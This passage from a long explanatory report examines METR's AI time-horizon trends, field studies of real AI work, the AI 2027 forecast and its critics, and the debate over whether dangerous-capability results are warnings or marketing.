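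METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed a doubling time of about seven months. The faster rates come from later analyses that give more weight to recent models, but some coverage of the update attributes a four-month doubling to the original chart. Readers of that coverage could think the trend had barely changed since 2025, although the newer estimate is nearly twice as fast.

The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. In one, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In another, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers are well placed to judge these because they do similar work themselves. The skill matters because AI research depends on choosing what to measure as well as writing the code to measure it.

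Press accounts of the evaluation-design task don't quite agree. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But it also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

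The first two statements can both be true if an evaluation could meet METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to use. Faisal's broader statement is harder to reconcile with "borderline above". The accounts support the narrower finding that models had improved at designing evaluations over the year but hadn't become much help to METR.

The gap between the two kinds of task may exist because reinforcement learning relies on answers that software can check. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where people may disagree about what counts as success or have to wait months to find out. Companies could still find ways to train models for such work, so the gap doesn't prove that there is a permanent limit.

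Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters therefore have a precise-looking growth rate for the kind of work AI does best but lack one for the kind that may slow AI research.

### From a working day to a working month

Forecasters often ask when AI will reach a horizon of one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, that takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. The waiting time then depends on the doubling time:

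| Doubling time | Basis | From 16 hours to a month | From 16 hours to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | Trend since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 12 months | 25 months |
| 4.3 months | Trend since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 6.8 months | Close to the long-run trend | 23 months | 47 months |

(A working year here is twelve working months, or 2,004 hours.)

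Assuming a doubling time of 6.8 months instead of 3.6 delays the projected month-long horizon by about 11 months and the year-long one by about 22. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true current horizon were 10 hours instead of 16, the month-long horizon would come about two and a half months later at the faster rate and about five months later at the slower one.

If growth returns to its old, slower pace, the time horizon would still rise from 16 hours in spring 2026 to a month in spring 2028. METR's original extrapolation pointed to 2030, so recent progress has already brought the date forward by about two years.

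Both slopes have reasonable arguments behind them. The trend since 2024 reflects how companies train models now, particularly the shift to reasoning models, and a forecaster who gives equal weight to 2019 may be averaging in methods that nobody uses anymore. The long-run trend covers more years, so a forecaster who relies on it is less likely to mistake a burst of progress for a permanent change. Its doubling time also changed by less than a day when METR changed the task suite, though this is partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

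All four rows also assume that growth stays exponential. In 2025 METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which grows ever faster, and the exponential fitted much better. METR doesn't use an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but there may still be one.

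Others expect growth to speed up, since an AI that could do everything people can would have no limit on task length. The date then depends heavily on how quickly growth accelerates, and METR has little data on that.

It's also unclear what a month-long horizon would allow an AI to do. Most months-long projects involve working with other people, while the tasks METR had used as of January were all self-contained and involved no interaction with people. The January note asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works completely alone. It says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that would distinguish between the two.

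## Records of real work set against benchmark results

Software grades most of METR's time-horizon tasks, but employers want to know whether AI speeds up real work or does it well enough for a customer to accept. Researchers and AI companies have begun to measure this directly. AI usually looks much less capable in their records than on benchmarks, though people dispute the size of the gap and the reasons for it.

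### A trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 to measure how AI affected the speed of programmers who already knew their projects well. The 16 developers had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

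The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but jobs took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the trial is stronger evidence against a large speed-up than for a large slowdown.

At the time, METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about an hour. The two results are compatible because the horizon describes an AI working alone on tasks that METR timed with outsiders. The developers in the trial were insiders who could often make a change quickly themselves, and they spent time writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's code. The gap between their beliefs and the measured times is probably the trial's most useful finding, since much of the evidence that AI saves time comes from asking people.

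METR then ran a second trial with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI and new recruits were 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that recent models probably do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial is now unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld some tasks because they didn't want to work without AI where they expected it to help.

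A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back the jobs where AI helps. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour jobs, and AI would halve the time for five of them and do nothing for the rest. AI would save 25% of the total time, but the trial would find no saving if the developer held back those five jobs. Many developers had also started running several agents at once, so the time spent on one job no longer showed how much they got done in a day. The 19% slowdown was a fair finding about early 2025, but it is out of date as evidence about current AI.

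### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs tests on its solution. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes written by AI. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

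About half of the changes that passed the tests weren't good enough for the maintainers to accept, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. The maintainers had accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had already used. If about half of passing changes are acceptable, a model that scores 70% on the benchmark would produce an acceptable change about 35% of the time.

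The agents had one try, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after getting comments. Some of the rejected code might have needed only a round of feedback. The study therefore shows that a test score overstates how much work is ready to use, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't have produced acceptable code.

### Freelance projects and a public research contest

The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Half took more than about 11.5 hours. People compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

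When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Both systems are old by now, so their scores are weak evidence of what Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 can do. The scores are still useful for comparing a model's results on two kinds of test.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 214 minutes on METR's tasks. If its success curve had the same slope as Claude Opus 4.5's, it would have about a one-in-three chance of completing an 11.5-hour task, roughly twenty times its score on the index. Much of that difference may come from the type of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and many of the freelance projects are visual. Shortening GPT-5's horizon by that much gives a success rate of about 3% to 6%, fairly close to its actual score. The index is strong evidence against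 applying the software trend to all office work, but weaker evidence that the trend is inaccurate for software.

METR has also compared AI with people on a public research project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 82 records, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* explains how METR used the contest to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is the better buy only below that budget.

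METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It then had several models work alone to speed up an already fast version, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest. METR considers the human cost very uncertain. It also didn't test people and AI working together, which is how most AI research is done, and stronger models have come out since.

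### What OpenAI's agents complete

AI companies can see much more of this work than METR can, because their own researchers use agents all day. In November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for agents working without human help on tasks assigned by its researchers. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

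The October figures are much better than those from March, but they show how often researchers still have to step in. In September, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters because more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in that earlier report involved at least one human intervention.

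The rates also depend heavily on the type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) give these among others:

| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
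| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Code for running models for users | 25% |

(Some of these are broad categories and others are specific jobs, so they may overlap.)

Checking on a training run is close to a benchmark task, since the run is either healthy or not. Writing code for a large, changing system depends on much more knowledge that isn't in the prompt. But the tasks also differ in length, so the table can't show how much of the spread comes from the type of work.

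OpenAI's method has its own problems. In the September report, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out cases with an unclear outcome, which inflates the success rate if failures are harder to identify than successes. The mix of tasks also changes, and OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The success rate will rise if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate accordingly, even if the models stay the same, but it will fall if researchers respond to better models by delegating harder tasks.

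OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In one poll, 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. METR's first trial is a reason to be cautious about such polls, but an agent that fails half the time can still be useful if its failures are easy to spot.

### How Naam gets 33 and 41

Ramez Naam argues that these records contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. By his calculation, benchmarks imply that, at an 80% success rate, AI can do tasks 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes how the model works and how Google tested it. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card to October 13.

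Naam needs a METR horizon for each company's model, but METR's suite can't measure the newest models reliably. He therefore takes the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, converts it into the METR horizon that a model with that score should have, and divides by the company's own 80% horizon. His published ratios imply that the companies' horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Working backwards gives the benchmark side as well:

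| Source of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own model, converted from ECI | 6.6 hours, 33 times | 6.2 hours, 41 times |
| The AI 2027 scenario | 22 hours, 111 times | 17 hours, 114 times |
| Best model on September 1, converted from ECI | 26.7 hours, 133 times | 26.7 hours, 177 times |

(Naam gives the ratios and the 26.7 hours. The other hours are approximate.)

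Twelve minutes seems surprisingly short for agents that complete nearly half of two- to four-hour tasks, but METR's own curve gives a similar answer. Treating OpenAI's two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a scale of doublings, produces these horizons:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
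| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This is a rough calculation from two success rates per month, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. It supports Naam's central estimate for OpenAI but complicates his claim that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening. He bases that claim on the 80% horizon, which barely changes in this calculation, but the 50% horizon grows by a factor of 2.6 in seven months. That is a doubling about every five months, close to METR's recent trend.

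The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. If Astra can do tasks of about 40 hours half the time, as METR's November update suggests, its horizon is about 18 times OpenAI's implied 50% horizon. For Naam's best model at 80%, the ratio is 133. The gap a forecaster would have to explain is therefore much smaller at 50%, though still large.

The weakest step is dividing METR's hours by OpenAI's, since the two probably don't measure the same thing. METR's human times come mostly from skilled outsiders, while OpenAI's are estimates for work that its staff would otherwise do in a codebase they know. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers on a few of the same problems. If the same difference applied here, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 2- to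 7-fold, so it could account for most of Naam's result. But nobody has shown that it applies, and a few problems are weak evidence for any correction.

### The objections to his comparison

Naam himself lists three objections, the first being that ECI may not be the ideal measure. This is a serious problem for the exact ratios, because ECI relies mostly on exam-like tests and the conversion extends a relationship between two benchmarks to models for which one of them no longer works. Using the best available model instead of the company's own also quadruples the ratio.

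But the gap remains without the conversion. Naam's comparison with AI 2027 doesn't use ECI, though it tests one forecast rather than a measurement. Claude Opus 4.6 is a better check. In early 2026, METR measured its 80% horizon at a little over an hour, five or six times OpenAI's October figure, even though OpenAI's researchers were using newer models. Other reasonable curves would raise Opus 4.6's 80% horizon and make the gap larger.

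Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's records with a benchmark estimate for its own model. Anthropic could still be getting much better results in real work, and METR has found signs of faster progress there. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's and that it made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report. He wants the companies to compete on openness, which would help. Until Anthropic publishes comparable rates, his conclusion covers only OpenAI and Google.

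The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or to use a file it has no permission to open. Such tasks count as failures even though nobody could finish them. If a fifth of tasks were like this, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and one that made occasional mistakes on the other tasks would fall below that.

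Impossible tasks matter, but they probably can't explain the whole gap. If a fifth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, the agents' October success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and about 44%, and the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44. The 33-fold gap would shrink to about twelvefold. The 50% horizon would rise proportionally less, from 2 hours 13 minutes to 4 hours 8 minutes, so it is the better measure for comparing benchmarks with messy records, at least until somebody has counted the impossible tasks.

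### What else could explain the gap

The simplest explanation is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. Benchmark tasks are tidier than most real work, and METR (2026) says that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do within a year or two. Progress on such tasks is likely to be rapid, while real work also includes jobs that may stay out of reach for longer. The most direct evidence for this explanation is that maintainers rejected code that had passed the benchmark's tests.

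To measure the overstatement, a company could take a random sample of jobs its employees had already finished, with records of how long they took, and give them to agents as the employees had received them. All the jobs would be possible, since employees had finished them, but the recorded times would be those of insiders. METR could then time its usual outsiders on some of the same jobs to correct for the difference. If agents still did much worse than METR's curve predicted, the remaining gap would be due to the benchmark.

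Another possibility is that organizations haven't yet learned to use what the models can do. This is a good explanation for slow change in the wider economy, but a poor one for OpenAI's success rates. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, the company's coding agent, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. OpenAI's rates also count only tasks given to an agent, so people who avoid agents can't lower them.

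Poor use could still matter in a less obvious way if researchers write vague requests or the company hasn't given agents the access they need. An experiment could separate this from a lack of ability by improving the instructions and permissions while keeping the model and tasks fixed. If success rose sharply, the model could already do the work. For other companies, the better test would be to randomize access to agents across whole teams and compare finished work over several months. This would also avoid METR's problem with developers who hold back jobs or run several agents at once.

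The easiest explanation to check is that some tasks were impossible. OpenAI or Google could give experienced employees a random sample of the tasks that agents failed and publish the share the employees finished. Timing the employees would also show whether the AI correctly estimated how long the work takes people, which matters for every time horizon in the dispute.

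## The AI 2027 forecast and the distrust of numerical forecasting

Companies' own records show AI agents still failing at many short tasks, but some forecasters think AI will soon take over AI research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of this forecast, a detailed story in which AI takes over programming and then research during 2027. It has two endings, and people slow the race down in only one of them. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and US Vice President JD Vance mentioned the scenario in an interview. Critics have attacked its mathematics, and some doubt that anyone should put dates and percentages on such events at all.

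### From a trend line to a date

The calculation is in the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*. It estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods starts from METR's time-horizon trend:

1. Take the current horizon and the rate at which it doubles.
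2. Decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need.
3. Add time for the difference between METR's tasks and a real programming job.
4. Shorten the wait, because AI will speed up AI research along the way.

Only the first step uses direct measurements. Nobody has seen a superhuman coder, so the required horizon is a matter of opinion. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which shortens the forecast by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

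The other method begins with a forecast of when AI will saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems. It then estimates how long it will take to close each remaining gap, such as coping with very large codebases. This approach risks missing some gaps, since people have often found new ones after AI closed the old ones.

Many readers took 2027 to be the predicted date. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been the most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come later because the years after 2027 have a combined chance of 70%. The forecasters' overall medians for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2033.

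### A curve that reaches infinity

The model allowed for the possibility that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. The idea is that someone who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier. In one version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T, then all of them together take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

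So infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the first doubling period, and the horizon grows without limit by the end of that time. The table starts from a horizon of one hour, about that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet when *AI 2027* came out, and assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Horizon | Every doubling takes six months | Each takes 10% less time | Each takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
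| One working month | 3.7 years | 2.7 years | 5.1 years |
| One working year | 5.5 years | 3.4 years | 9.2 years |
| Ten working years | 7.1 years | 3.9 years | 14.5 years |
| 1,000 working years | 10.5 years | 4.4 years | 31.8 years |
| No limit | Never | 5 years | Never |

These curves are hard to tell apart using past data. The first three doublings take 18 months on the steady curve and about 16 on the accelerating one, a difference that METR's measurement errors could easily hide. The starting horizon also matters little on the accelerating curve, where a model that began at one second instead of one hour would reach an infinite horizon on the same day.

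### The critique and the new models

In June 2025 a forum writer called titotal published "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models". Titotal mainly objected that the forecasters had given little reason for the curve they chose, even though its assumed shape largely determined the answer. Titotal also objected that they had guessed the maximum score on RE-Bench to fit a curve to the benchmark, and that a graph they had shared online didn't match their model.

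The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* disagreed with most of this but admitted a few mistakes. The team thought guessing a maximum score was better than fitting no curve. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps shouldn't have been in the model.

In December 2025 the team released a replacement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. It forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. But the new model had the same weakness. METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out in January 2026 that a single parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, could move the Automated Coder's arrival anywhere from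 2028 to 2050. One of the forecasters replied that the range was even wider, because the model also allows growth to slow down. With his own settings, steady exponential growth gave 2035.

I think this is the most damaging criticism of the approach. If changing one poorly known number can move the date by 22 years, the model mostly calculates what follows from its users' opinions. That is still useful, because two people who disagree can find out which opinion divides them, but it isn't the kind of evidence that METR's chart seems to offer.

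The forecasters came to a similar view. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said that the horizon method had "huge weaknesses" and that they now preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If u is the uplift now and d is the doubling time of the gain, then the uplift after t months is

1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the gain (uplift minus 1), and a required uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.2, the higher of the two results in METR's second trial with programmers, the date would be May 2029. Disagreement about uplift therefore moves the forecast much less than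 disagreement about the shape of the horizon curve.

The evidence for the growth rate is weak, though, since most of it is self-reported. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but METR's first trial found that programmers could believe AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Lifland and colleagues reply that exaggeration can't explain the trend unless the exaggeration has grown. The estimated rate also depends on the low starting figure. If the first survey should have shown 1.5, the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every 2.7 months instead of every 2.0. The forecasters do use a slower rate than the raw surveys suggest.

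AI 2027 also forecasts from AI companies' revenue, and calls it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is somewhat encouraging, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three.

### How the 2025 predictions turned out

In early 2026 the team checked its scenario against events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. These are some of the individual results:

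| | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's lead over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The forecast for the coding benchmark was far off. The best score started at 72% and rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The forecast for time horizons was much more accurate. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Measured against the faulty graph that titotal had criticized, the pace was only 0.66 times the prediction, so the team's mistake in the graph had made its forecast look worse than it was.

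The 65% depends on how the team averaged the results. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the team averaged by category and got a lower number. A more serious objection is that the average hides the most important result. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the team estimated that this speed-up was only 17% of what it had predicted for the time, mainly because the team had decided its original estimate for early 2025 was too high.

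The team judged most of its qualitative predictions accurate, but it was grading its own work and admits that at least one prediction was easy. By August 2026, it thought events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

### Dates that moved out and back

Kokotajlo's stated median timelines have moved both earlier and later since the scenario came out. The older estimates are in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

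| When he gave it | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |

(An intelligence explosion is a rapid run of AI systems building better AI systems. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world.)

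In January 2026, newspapers treated the later dates as a retreat. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays an article from The Guardian, says in its headline that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. It also quotes Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report and thought people were starting to recognize how much real-world inertia would delay change.

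The forecast dates then moved much closer. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder had been January 2030. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

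The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI (about 2^0.8), which is five months ahead of the scenario. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening.

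Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of extending the new trend. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The older model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure, and a later date when the runs also had to match a slower pace in May. They say they published in a hurry and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt these would change the conclusion.

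A result that surprising should also raise some doubt about the estimate. Suppose the chance of so large a speed-up was 4%, and METR had a 60% chance of reporting one if it existed and a 10% chance if it didn't. The report would then raise the probability to only 20%. The forecasters could reply that the surprise discredits the old model that produced the 4%, and that they had other evidence. But much of that evidence also comes from Anthropic. Naam wants forecasters to work from data on real tasks, such as the less impressive records from OpenAI and Google.

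### The case against putting numbers on it

Gary Marcus, who has called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, compares this sort of extrapolation to predicting the weight of a growing baby. A baby who grows from 7.5 pounds at birth to 15 pounds at five months would weigh about 126 million pounds at age ten if its weight kept doubling at that rate.

Marcus's joke works because we know how children grow. Doctors have weighed millions of them, so we know when the doubling will stop. We have no comparable record for AI, so Marcus can't say where the curve will bend, and the forecasters can't rule out that it will bend soon. His analogy is a good reason to doubt a distant extrapolation, but a weak reason to doubt the next doubling or two.

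Narayanan and Kapoor developed a fuller alternative in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. In their view, after a method is invented, companies still have to build useful products from it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. A benchmark can show rapid progress in methods while products and ways of working barely change.

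Narayanan and Kapoor also object to using probabilities of AI catastrophe as a basis for policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid from physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a settled theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the resulting percentages are guesses, even though they look like measurements. They prefer policies that would make society more resilient whichever forecast is right.

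This argument is stronger against a probability of human extinction than against a date for an Automated Coder. Researchers have data on programming, however imperfect, and they can check the Automated Coder forecast within a few years. In November 2025 the two groups published a statement of common ground, which the AI Futures Project lists among its posts. They agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon and that AI might still fail at ordinary tasks.

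Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the whole debate. In "The AI Con" (2025), they treat predictions of AI doom and of AI utopia as two forms of the same hype, because both persuade people that the technology is enormously powerful and distract from the harm it does now. Their argument is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who profits from a forecast, but it can't show that the forecast is wrong.

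In "Trust in Numbers" (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials and experts rely on calculation most when outsiders don't trust their judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, made its cost-benefit analysis of dams and canals more formal because powerful opponents kept challenging its projects. Calculations persuade people because they appear to follow rules that apply to everyone, so they seem less like one person's opinion.

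*AI 2027* fits Porter's account quite well. Readers who would have dismissed "a few of us think it could be soon" took notice of simulations and probability curves, even though these depended on a few people's opinions about the required horizon and the shape of growth. But the team also published its calculation, which critics could check in a way they can't check a vague warning. This allowed Titotal to find the faulty graph and the guessed maximum.

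### What the forecasters say in reply

The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* addresses the charge that the team just extends straight lines. The team jokes about liking them and writes that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50*, Lifland concedes that vague claims are more likely to be true. He thinks detailed claims are worth making even when each one is unlikely, because they give people a specific hypothesis to examine.

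The team's main defense is that explicit numbers can be scored. If the scenario had only said that AI would improve quickly, nobody could have calculated that progress was at 65% of the expected pace. People who refuse to forecast also have to act. A government that decides in 2026 to wait until 2030 before regulating research automation is assuming that not much will happen in the meantime, and nobody can hold it to an assumption it hasn't stated.

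Narayanan and Kapoor could answer, with partial justification, that a resilience policy doesn't need a date. But it does need a view on how much time there is to build resilience, and their own expectation of slow change is also a forecast.

Scoring also has limits that the forecasters tend to understate, and it works better for short-term questions with clear answers. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so hardly any outcome in the next few decades would count against it. The November forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. OpenAI has already paused training more than once this year, so if 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the team and its critics may disagree about whether that condition was met.

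### How other forecasters have done

The AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey of such questions for 2025 and analyzed the results with the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI. Participants overestimated the best SWE-bench Verified score, expecting it to reach 88% by the end of the year when it reached 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

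Skeptical forecasts have also missed, sometimes by a wider margin. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025. The result shows that a good record in politics and economics doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI, though one mathematics contest can't show that the superforecasters' longer-term views are wrong too.

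Experts' answers about the more distant future are hard to use. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under a definition covering every task and 2116 under one covering every occupation. These dates shouldn't be 69 years apart if the respondents had thought both definitions through. An average of prediction markets and forecasting sites gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030.

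METR (2025) asked a smaller panel of experts and superforecasters a question closer to the mechanism behind *AI 2027*, which was how likely they thought a threefold acceleration in AI progress was. When they imagined that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, both groups raised their estimates and moved closer together, to medians of 20.5% and 18%. Even then, most didn't expect the kind of acceleration the scenario depends on.

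The two groups also agreed that they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many of them already expected this by 2027. Another saturated benchmark is therefore unlikely to change many minds, but success on a month-long research project might.

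## Dangerous capability results read as warnings or as marketing

Forecasts like *AI 2027* concern future systems, but AI companies also say some models they have already built are dangerous. They base this claim on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in cyberattacks or biology. An alarming result is also evidence to customers and investors that the company has built something powerful, so people argue about whether it is a warning or a sales pitch.

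### GPT-2 and "criti-hype"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, and said it wouldn't release the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". It published a much smaller version first and larger ones in May and August. That August, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put their own copy of the full model online after training it with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

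Skeptics have cited GPT-2 as a false alarm since its release. They have a point, because the wave of abuse that OpenAI feared didn't follow. But OpenAI had described its delay in releasing the model as an experiment in how to publish such work, and its warning may have been sincere even though it was mistaken.

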